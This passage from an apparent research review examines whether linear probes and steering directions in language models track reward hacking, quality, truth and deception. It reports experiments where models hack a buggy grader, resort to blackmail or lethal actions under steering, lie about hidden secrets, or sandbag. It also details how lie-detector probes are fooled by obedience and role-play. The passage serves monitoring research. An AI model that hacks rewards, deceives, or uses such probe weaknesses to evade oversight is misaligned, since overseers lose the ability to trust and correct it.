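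|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authored | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Self-generated | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Placebo | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The authored direction beat the placebo by only 0.11 in the residual stream, and the placebo scored almost twice as high as the authored direction in the weight gradients. The F₀.₅ score from guessing also depends on how many of the answers are hacks. If a third of them were, flagging every answer would score 0.38, so a score of 0.37 could be no better than guessing.

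The 0.69 for true labels suggests that the residual stream did contain a usable direction for hacking, and that it could not be recovered from the made-up examples. A contrast can look right to a person and still differ from the real behaviour in important ways.

Another test in the corrected setup showed poor specificity. The researcher used the hacking direction to set the adapters' starting weights, so that hacks would collect in the adapter due for deletion. Deleting that adapter cut the hacking rate from 0.529 to 0.195. But when the researcher reversed the direction's sign, which should have sent the hacks to the wrong adapter, the finished model's hacking rate was still only 0.22.

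The experiment was very small, with one 4-billion-parameter model, one kind of loophole, one graphics card and runs of 30 to 60 steps, so it is weak evidence about how well directions detect reward hacking in general. It is still good evidence that a placebo can expose a confound that a random direction misses.

### Steering along directions that should do nothing

Control directions, which are chosen to be unrelated to the behavior being tested, can also change what a model writes. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team steered GLM-5 with two directions. One contrasted a book on the top shelf with a book on the bottom shelf, and the other represented being under evaluation. Both changed how often the model resorted to blackmail by about the same amount.

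Random directions aren't always harmless either. The web post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a direction in Qwen3.6-27B that contrasts "a script will check your answer" with "a person will rate your answer". Steering towards the script made the model more willing to take violent actions. A commenter pointed out that the two prompts differ both in who grades the answer and in what counts as good, since the script checks correctness and the person judges overall quality. The commenter built a direction for each difference, removed the part they shared, and steered with both, and also with a random direction of the same length as the original.

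The table shows how often the steered model leaked information or chose a lethal action in simulated workplace scenarios. A negative steering strength pushes the model towards the human grader, and a positive one pushes it towards the script.

| Direction | Leaking at −0.3 | Leaking at +0.3 | Lethal action at −0.3 | Lethal action at +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
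| Who grades | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| What counts as good | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

On leaking, the random direction changed the rate by 46 points between the two strengths, close to the original direction's 58 points. The rate moved the opposite way, but this doesn't distinguish the original direction from a random one, because the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. On lethal actions, the original direction had a much larger effect than the random one, changing the rate by 70 points compared with 18.

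The two component directions show that the label "automated grader" was misleading. Nearly all the effect on leaking came from the contrast between correctness and overall quality, not from who was grading. On a questionnaire about power-seeking, the unsteered model scored 19, compared with 42 when steered with the direction for who grades and 13 when steered with the direction for what counts as good. These were quick tests of one model with a single random direction, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that one plausible contrast combined two different ones.

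In other studies, fitted directions clearly beat random ones. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction for using analogies raised Gemma-2-9B's score on the main measure from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Difference-of-means directions did substantially better than random directions of equal length, directions fitted on shuffled labels, and controls matched for how much they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

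Raj's results are the best evidence here that ordinary steering directions carry information about the behaviour they are named after. But random and shuffled directions are easier to beat than a placebo, because neither comes from a consistent difference between texts. Beating a control also doesn't show that steering leaves everything else unchanged. Raj chose steering strengths that seemed to lower scores by at most one percentage point on any of three ability tests. On fresh data, only 37.5% of those settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

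In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B, an open language model, along the probe's direction while it wrote. At the second-highest strength, positive steering raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points and negative steering lowered it by 24. A random direction also lowered the share, but the probe's direction had a larger effect both ways. Steering also changed how often events altered a character's inner state or the story's physical world, so the effect was not specific to relationships.

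### A probe that detected what anyone could see

A probe that separates hacks from honest answers almost perfectly, on answers the model wrote itself, may still be detecting something much simpler than hacking. Another small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to work out sums from left to right. The grader had a planted bug that made it accept both the right answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept both −5 and 55.

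The model never found the bug on its own, so the researcher put the wrong answer in the prompt as "a previous attempt", added an example that copied it, and made the sums longer so that calculating the answer would often fail. The model then switched to copying. Within about five training steps, the share of hacked answers rose from 0 to 1 and true accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.

A logistic regression on the average activation of the model's answer separated hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. The researcher compared it with much cruder methods.

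| Method | Performance |
|---|---|
| Probe on the answer's activations | AUROC 0.998 |
| Size of the final number | AUROC 0.98 |
| The model's own probability for its output | AUROC 0.91 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | AUROC 0.54 |
| Check whether the answer matches the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

The size of the number predicts the label because turning minuses into pluses makes the total larger. The shuffled labels show that the probe hadn't simply memorised its training examples, but not that it detects hacking, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the size of the number. The probe could be responding to copying, large numbers, very short answers or some mixture. Printing the correct answer as the hint would separate some of these possibilities, since copying it would no longer be a hack.

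A more useful comparison is how much a probe adds to simple checks of the text, and this probe added nothing. Anyone who can check whether two strings match therefore doesn't need it. The probe also gave no early warning, with an AUROC of 0.565 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

A probe would be more useful for detecting hacks that look like honest work. To produce some, the researcher changed the grader to require several lines of working, without checking whether the working was right. The model learned to do the sums rather than disguise a hack, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This was one run of a very small model on a toy task, so it doesn't show that disguised hacks are rare. A probe validated only on obvious hacks still has to be tested on disguised ones.

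### The value axis

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports the most thorough search for a general signal of quality in this group of studies. The search was for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks *value*, the reinforcement learning term for the reward expected from the current position. For a language model, this means how likely its current approach is to succeed. Such a direction would be a natural choice of reward because it could score an answer before it was finished.

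They built it from a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. The only feedback is +1 or −1. After several paragraphs, the player works out the criterion and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games, including both the player's confused turns and the successful ones, so that the researchers could control when the player discovered the criterion.

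Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen on the games and took the first paragraph after the discovery in each. They averaged the activations of the tokens after the word or symbol that satisfied the criterion and subtracted the average for the tokens before it. The mean of this difference over all the games is the axis. For "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the axis points from the first half of the sentence to the second. A text's score is the average cosine similarity between its activations and the axis. In two middle layers, the axis distinguished tokens after the key word from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to fit it.

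That AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph than the "before" tokens. A direction for position in a paragraph could pass the same test, and testing on new criteria doesn't remove this confound. The player has also usually stated the right criterion before starting the paragraph, so a good estimate of success should already be fairly high before the key word appears. The key word certainly changes whether the player has done what was asked, but it may not change that estimate much. A placebo would be easy to build by subtracting early tokens from late ones in paragraphs where the player satisfies no criterion.

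The tokens that the axis promotes are not enough to establish what it represents. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the axis by the matrix that turns activations into next-token predictions, and listed the 30 tokens it promotes most. They highlight encouraging ones, such as the Chinese for "figure out a way" and "bonus points". But the top two are Chinese phrases meaning "other issues" and "omission", and the list also includes "again", "next time" and "also", which would fit a direction for continuing a text.

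The tests in other settings are more convincing, because most of them compare texts at similar positions. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, then asked it whether each answer was correct. Scores on the axis were higher for "yes" than for "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the pattern reversed, so the axis doesn't simply respond to the word "yes". The score just before Qwen's reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Solutions containing phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually" scored lower than the rest, and the score dropped sharply just before the model changed course.

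The code test used 225 correct programs, each damaged in four ways. The correct programs scored higher on average than the damaged versions of every type. The gap was largest when lines were shuffled, at 1.05 standard deviations, followed by renaming variables to single letters, at 0.69. Logical bugs and syntax errors produced smaller gaps.

Consistently renaming a variable lowered the score more than introducing a logical bug did, which is a problem for any claim that the axis measures correctness. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, so a measure of whether the code works should fall only for the bug. The larger drop for renaming suggests that the axis partly measures how tidy or familiar the code looks.

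Steering changed Qwen's behaviour as expected. When Jiang and colleagues pushed activations towards high value, Qwen more often said that a partial solution would turn out right, and it backtracked less. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds). Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects. These tests measured how sure the model sounded and how much it explained, but not whether its answers improved.

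In one of their own examples, the task is to decide whether one string can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it into ascending order. Steering towards high value removed the type hints from Qwen's solution but kept the same incorrect algorithm. Given "ba" and "ab", it returns no, although sorting "ba" once gives "ab". The low-value version, which has long comments, fails on the same input.

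### Preferring "grapefruit"

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether training could shift scores on the value axis. They used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. After training, the copies chose the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. Although the training made no use of the value axis, the share of tests in which the preferred word scored highest on it rose from 21% to 36.2%, with increases in 44 of the 50 models. In ordinary sentences containing the preferred word, the score rose about 25 times as much as it did for words the model had not been trained to prefer.

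The effect also spread to unrelated work. When the researchers asked these models to use their preferred word in naming functions and variables, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if they had been steered towards high value. Other words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. In one published example, the task is to find when the last ant falls off a plank. The model that preferred "vase" wrote a short solution with no comments that swaps the two ends of the plank. On a plank of length 4, an ant that starts at position 1 and walks left falls off at time 1, but the program returns 3. With a neutral word, the solution to the same problem had comments and the ends the right way round.

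Jiang and colleagues read the axis as an estimate of expected success that sets how confidently the model proceeds. They have a reasonable case. The axis came from a word game but worked on mathematics and code, and its score fell before the model abandoned an approach. When they trained Qwen on one set of questions, scores rose for correct answers to new questions of the same kind, but not for a different mathematics benchmark. The results for preferred words can also fit this reading. DPO made choosing "grapefruit" the successful move, so an estimate of success should rise when the model chooses it.

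The other reading is that the axis tracks confidence regardless of the quality of the work. Most of the evidence fits both readings, because a reasonably well-calibrated model is more confident when it is more likely to succeed. The cases that distinguish them mostly favour confidence. Renaming variables doesn't make a program less likely to work, nor does naming one "grapefruit" make it more likely to, so an accurate estimate of success at coding shouldn't move in either case. The axis might still be a crude estimate of success that mixes the current task with whatever training has rewarded, but it would then share the main weakness of a confidence score.

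The best test of the two readings would compare right and wrong answers that the model gives with equal confidence. If the right answers still score higher on the axis, the axis carries information about success beyond confidence. The mathematics tests instead compare the axis with the model's stated assessments of its own answers.

The first reading isn't much better than the second for someone who wants a quality score, because expected success depends on the goal, and training can set an arbitrary goal. The scores also depend heavily on the request. In a sample of about 57,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, the highest-scoring ones tended to be requests to extract a fact from a passage in a fixed format. The lowest-scoring ones included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Comparing scores across prompts would therefore mostly reward narrow requests.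 The version of Qwen without the later training that turns it into an assistant did not show this pattern.

Jiang and colleagues used the same games to find a second direction, which they call a boundary axis, by contrasting the whole paragraph after the discovery with the one in which the discovery happened. Adding this axis to a word in the user's list raised the rate at which Qwen chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. Adding the value axis had no such effect. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to win approval, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own course. But the boundary axis also rose for the preferred words after DPO, so if it does represent what wins approval, training can still raise it for a word like "grapefruit".

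### What cosine similarity can't show

Comparing a quality direction with a direction fitted to a possible confound, such as length, is not a reliable way to check for that confound. The quality score can still depend on length when the cosine between the two directions is near zero, and a cosine near one does not establish that the two scores measure the same thing.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives each feature two vectors. The *representation vector* aᵢ is what the model adds to the activation when feature i is present. The *probe vector* bᵢ is what a researcher uses to read it. If zⱼ is the amount of feature j in a text, the activation is the sum of all the zⱼaⱼ, and the reading for feature i is

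bᵢ·h = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + …

A probe's reading is accurate only if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 0 for every other feature j. So a feature's probe must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The formula doesn't directly limit the angle between two probes or between two representation vectors.

A case with four dimensions shows how far this can go. Let the vectors for correctness and length be

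| Feature | Representation vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Length | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The correctness probe gives 1 on correctness and 0 on length, and the length probe does the opposite, so each measures its own feature perfectly. Yet the cosine between the two probes is 0.9, because each has a 3 in the last entry. That entry is always zero in the activations, so the 3s don't affect either probe's output. Replacing each 3 with a 10 raises the cosine to 0.99. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that the same construction works for very large numbers of features, as long as only a few are present in any one text.

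Conversely, a direction can have zero cosine with a length direction and still give scores that are badly confounded with length. Suppose correctness adds (1,0) to a two-dimensional activation and length adds (1,1). Projecting the activation onto (0,1) gives length exactly, but projecting it onto the orthogonal direction (1,0) gives correctness plus length.

A second theorem rules out the first kind of surprise when no representation or probe vector is longer than 1 and the readings are exact. Each feature's probe must then point the same way as its representation vector, and different features must have perpendicular directions. The guarantee weakens quickly as the vectors get longer. If they can be up to 1.1 long, the limit on the cosine between two different features' probes is 0.56. In the four-dimensional case, the vectors are about 3.2 long.

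Researchers usually can't measure these lengths because they don't know the model's scale for a feature, but they can sometimes estimate the angle between a feature's probe and its representation vector. If the cosine of that angle is c and the readings are exact, another feature's probe can have a cosine of up to √(1 − c²) with the first probe. For honesty in Qwen, the classifier's direction and the difference of means had a cosine of 0.80. If the difference of means is close to the true representation vector, a probe for something unrelated to honesty could have a cosine of 0.6 with the honesty probe.

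The theorems describe only what is possible, and in real models cosine similarity does carry some information. Raj steered models along the direction for one behaviour and measured the effect on another behaviour. The cosine similarity between the two behaviours' directions predicted that effect better than chance, but only modestly. Researchers can therefore use it to choose which confounds to test for first.

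## Truth, belief and honesty as targets

The fifth premise is that a probe's readings stay accurate on new inputs. Researchers have tested this most often on probes for truth and lying, where labels are easier to get than for quality. Raters who disagree about which of two essays is better can still agree that Paris is in France. If a truth direction fails when the wording or the conversation changes, we have little reason to expect a helpfulness direction to do better.

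### Four targets

A "truth score" could measure whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model asserts only what it believes (honesty), or whether the statement is plausible or widely held. All four give the same result for "Paris is in France", but three less ordinary sentences are enough to distinguish every pair of these measures.

| Sentence | True | Believed | Honest | Plausible or widely held |
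|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms Lee is the mayor", from a model trained before Ms Lee lost an election | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Humans have exactly five senses", from a model that has learned otherwise but goes along with the user | no | no | no | yes |
| "The Sun goes round the Earth", in a translation the user asked for | no | no | yes | no |

The translation counts as honest because the model is passing on someone else's claim and asserts nothing itself.

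The right target depends on the use. A developer who wants fewer false answers needs to measure truth. An auditor looking for concealment needs to measure belief and honesty, because a truth probe would also flag innocent mistakes like the one about the mayor. Even a perfect honesty score would miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably do this.

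Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think they might, and borrow three conditions for a pattern of activations to count as a belief. The pattern must carry information about whether a statement is true, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The last condition gives a simple test for a belief probe. If the model mistakenly believes that Ms Lee is the mayor, the probe should score "Ms Lee is the mayor" as true.

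### Contrast-consistent search

A truth probe would be most useful for statements whose truth people don't already know, but people can't label those statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one.

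1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, answered "Yes" (x⁺) and answered "No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both versions and record the last token's activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Fit a linear probe p, which turns an activation into a probability that the answer is right, by minimising the average over all questions of

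L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could do this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. It equals 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe with each end as "true" and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

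Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A belief probe should stay accurate like this when a model's output departs from what it has learned. However, the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

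### Other features satisfy the same logic

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let h(q) be 1 if question q contains the letter z, and 0 if it doesn't. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The loss is then

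[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

because h is always 0 or 1. This probe has a perfect loss, and it answers "yes" to exactly the questions that contain a z.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe. For any set of questions, replacing p with 1 − p for both versions of each question reverses the probe's answers. The loss stays the same, once its second term is adjusted to treat high and low probabilities alike. Flipping the right questions can therefore turn any probe into any other classifier without changing the loss.

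The theorems show that a low CCS loss is no evidence of having found truth. CCS may still not find a probe for whether a question contains a z in practice, since a linear probe on real activations may be unable to compute this.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that CCS can fail in practice. They tested it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using contrast pairs that called each film review positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

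In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Unlike the "Banana" result, this one has a possible alternative explanation, which makes it less damaging. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so a probe that tracked the model's own expected answer might also have predicted Alice's opinion.

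*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, CCS tends to find the next most prominent difference, which may not be knowledge.

CCS sometimes does even worse. Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30B with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had mostly learned to detect negation, even though each group's average activation had been subtracted.

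Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability as well as "true" does. For either property, the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it lacks it add up to one. Consistency alone therefore can't separate the first column of the table from the last.

### Labelled truth directions

Training a probe on true/false labels keeps it from learning the difference between Banana and Shed instead of truth, but it can still learn other confounds. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on LLaMA 30B's activations to classify statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics as true or false. Accuracy was 81–83% on science facts, which were left out of the training data, but 37–41% on negated science facts, worse than guessing. Adding the original science facts and some negated statements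 about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science facts to only 53–60%.

A likely explanation, from Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth*, is that a probe may respond to how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France".

The same datasets can separate truth from plausible text. LLaMA-2-70B still gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth correlated with the probability the model gave the text at 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. A probe trained on both kinds can't do well using probability alone.

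Marks and Tegmark call their method a *mass-mean probe*. With the data centred on zero, it is the difference of means turned into a probability:

p(h) = σ((μ₁ − μ₀)·h)

The correction for spread described earlier is used only for new statements from the same dataset, because the spread may be different in other datasets.

Probes transferred well to new topics in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Those trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, classified more than 95% of Spanish–English translations correctly. The plausibility of the text can't easily explain this, because probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements were the less likely ones.

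Marks and Tegmark also tested whether steering could make the models label false statements "TRUE". They used a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although the two classified statements about equally well.

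But a mass-mean direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70. As with the vampires and werewolves, a contrast that wasn't about the target had much of the same effect. This may be partly because the steering tests used ordinary translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide.

Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they still can't tell whether their direction tracks truth or what people commonly believe.

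### Probes for strategic deception

A deception probe is meant to detect when the model itself is lying, whereas a truth probe can be applied to any statement, whoever makes it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on two kinds of data. The first paired true science facts with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and they fitted a logistic regression to the activations on all but the last five tokens of each fact. The second used short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a test.

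The first dataset uses the same facts under both instructions, so the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction. This is a weakness because that effect might include an intention to deceive, but the probe might also be detecting only the word "dishonest".

In the original headline result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

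For monitoring, the 1% false positive rate matters more than the correction. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, then out of 100,000 responses the corrected probe would catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. A 96% detection rate would raise that to only about 9%.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also ran a larger test of four lie detectors. Two were activation probes, one of them like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues'. The other, a new probe called Did-You-Lie, reads the activations at the model's reply when it is asked "Did you lie?" after its answer. A third detector used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth was another model that read the written reasoning.

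In the first half of the test, prompts told or encouraged 31 models to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. The second half used 13 models that had been fine-tuned to hide something. One had learned to assume the user was a woman. It used the feminine *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information when asked about the user's gender. In both cases it stated the secret in its written reasoning, so Cooney and colleagues could tell that the denial was a lie.

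All four detectors worked on prompted lies, and they tended to work better on more capable models. The trained lies were much harder to detect. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|
| The two earlier methods | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
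| Model reading the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The last row overstates how well the reasoning monitor works, because Cooney and colleagues built the models to reveal their secrets in their reasoning. The first row is stronger evidence against the probes. Earlier benchmarks also reported near-chance results on trained lies, but the models in them may not have been lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. That objection is much weaker for the 13 new models.

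Testing lie detectors is still somewhat circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose, and these may not include the lies that matter most.

### Role-play and obedience

A probe that does well on prompted lies may be detecting the request to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by having three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from *1984*. The paper counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie.

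Most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this confound by placing both kinds of answer after the character's prompt.

They also built three tests in which the false answer had a feature that usually goes with truth. In one, the false answer was the more likely text. In another, it matched the private belief of the character the model was playing. In the third, it fit an instruction that the true answer did not. For example, the model was told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

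The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear, so they differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
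| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the obedience test, an AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe nearly always gave the higher score to the wrong sum in the right brackets. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test, and it scored 0 on the test of private beliefs. These probes seem to respond to obedience at least as strongly as to truth, which makes some sense, since developers train assistants to tell the truth and to follow instructions.

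The results for the characters are more open to dispute. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying in the ordinary sense, and someone could argue that a good honesty probe should treat the performance like the translation in the first table. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can harm a user whatever the model's reason for producing it. The obedience test doesn't depend on that choice, because 7 plus 6 is 13 however honesty is defined.

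### Directions that flip during a conversation

A direction can also change its meaning within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a logistic regression to Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after simple factual questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, false answers scored higher than true ones.

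The probe might have been tracking whichever answer fits the situation, as the value axis may do. So Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with labels for the real facts, and obtained a direction that held up under that prompt. They then replayed longer conversations, measuring the direction with the margin

M = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means that the probe favours the false answers overall.

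In one conversation, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions about chakras. The model's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

The same thing happened in a conversation about whether the model is conscious. The chakra result is stronger evidence, because people disagree on the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). CCS did no better, usually scoring below chance on questions about the subject of a long conversation and sometimes being unreliable even on general facts.

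The evidence suggests that the model is playing a part rather than changing its mind. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that it was conscious and the other that it wasn't, the scores rose and fell depending on which copy was speaking. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect, so reading about an idea isn't enough to cause these swings. Under either explanation, the direction is a poor detector of falsehoods, because it fails when the model starts giving false answers.

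The study used only a few conversations, most of them chosen or written to be dramatic, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, it shows that good results on short prompts don't guarantee good results on long ones.

### Two kinds of "cannot tell"

Honesty also includes admitting when there isn't enough evidence to answer. Models may represent different kinds of ignorance differently, so a single direction for "cannot tell" may not capture them all. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a video-capable model, paired videos of simulated physics scenes, with one answerable and one unanswerable version of each scene. In some of the unanswerable videos, a wall hid the outcome. In others, the system was chaotic and the video stopped too early, for example while dice were still tumbling.

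Pramono and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from the hidden-outcome data and another from the chaotic data. The cosine between the two was at most 0.08, so they were nearly orthogonal. When the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know", steering with the hidden-outcome directions raised how often it declined to answer answerable questions from 11% to 75%. Steering with the chaotic directions raised it only to 15%, although the chaotic direction worked well on other chaotic scenes.

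The two kinds are still partly related. A logistic regression trained on hidden outcomes detected unanswerable chaotic videos with an AUROC of 0.757, and one trained on chaotic videos detected hidden outcomes with an AUROC of 0.882. These figures are slightly inflated because Pramono and colleagues picked the best layer using the test data. They are compatible with the small cosine, partly because these probes came from a different method and different layers.

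The directions for other kinds of abstention overlap slightly. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) derived directions from ambiguous questions, questions about made-up people and things, and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, the cosines between these directions were 0.09 to 0.19, which is small but above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in a space of that size.

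Because of this overlap, when Itai and colleagues steered the model away from refusing harmful requests, it also became more willing to answer questions about things that don't exist. Before steering, when asked who played a made-up film character, the model said that it didn't recall the character. After steering, it named an actress who doesn't exist. A probe for one kind of "cannot tell" may therefore pick up some cases of another, but it may not pick up all of them.

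### Does broader training data help?

Defenders of truth probes reply that most of these failures come from narrow training data. If so, the remedy is to add examples that separate truth from the confound, as the mixed cases separated correctness from length in the worked example.

The new probe in the table above is the best evidence for this reply. Von Klinski and colleagues started with true and false statements, some negated, and added a third topic and a new kind of example. In the new examples, an instruction forces the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, so the false answer is both the obedient one and the likely one. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is not very surprising, since the training data targeted that confound directly. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. Its AUROC on the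 characters was at least 0.900 in each of three models.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. The probe trained on the most data, 129,776 replies, scored worst on the obedience test. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, even to datasets with quite different sentences.

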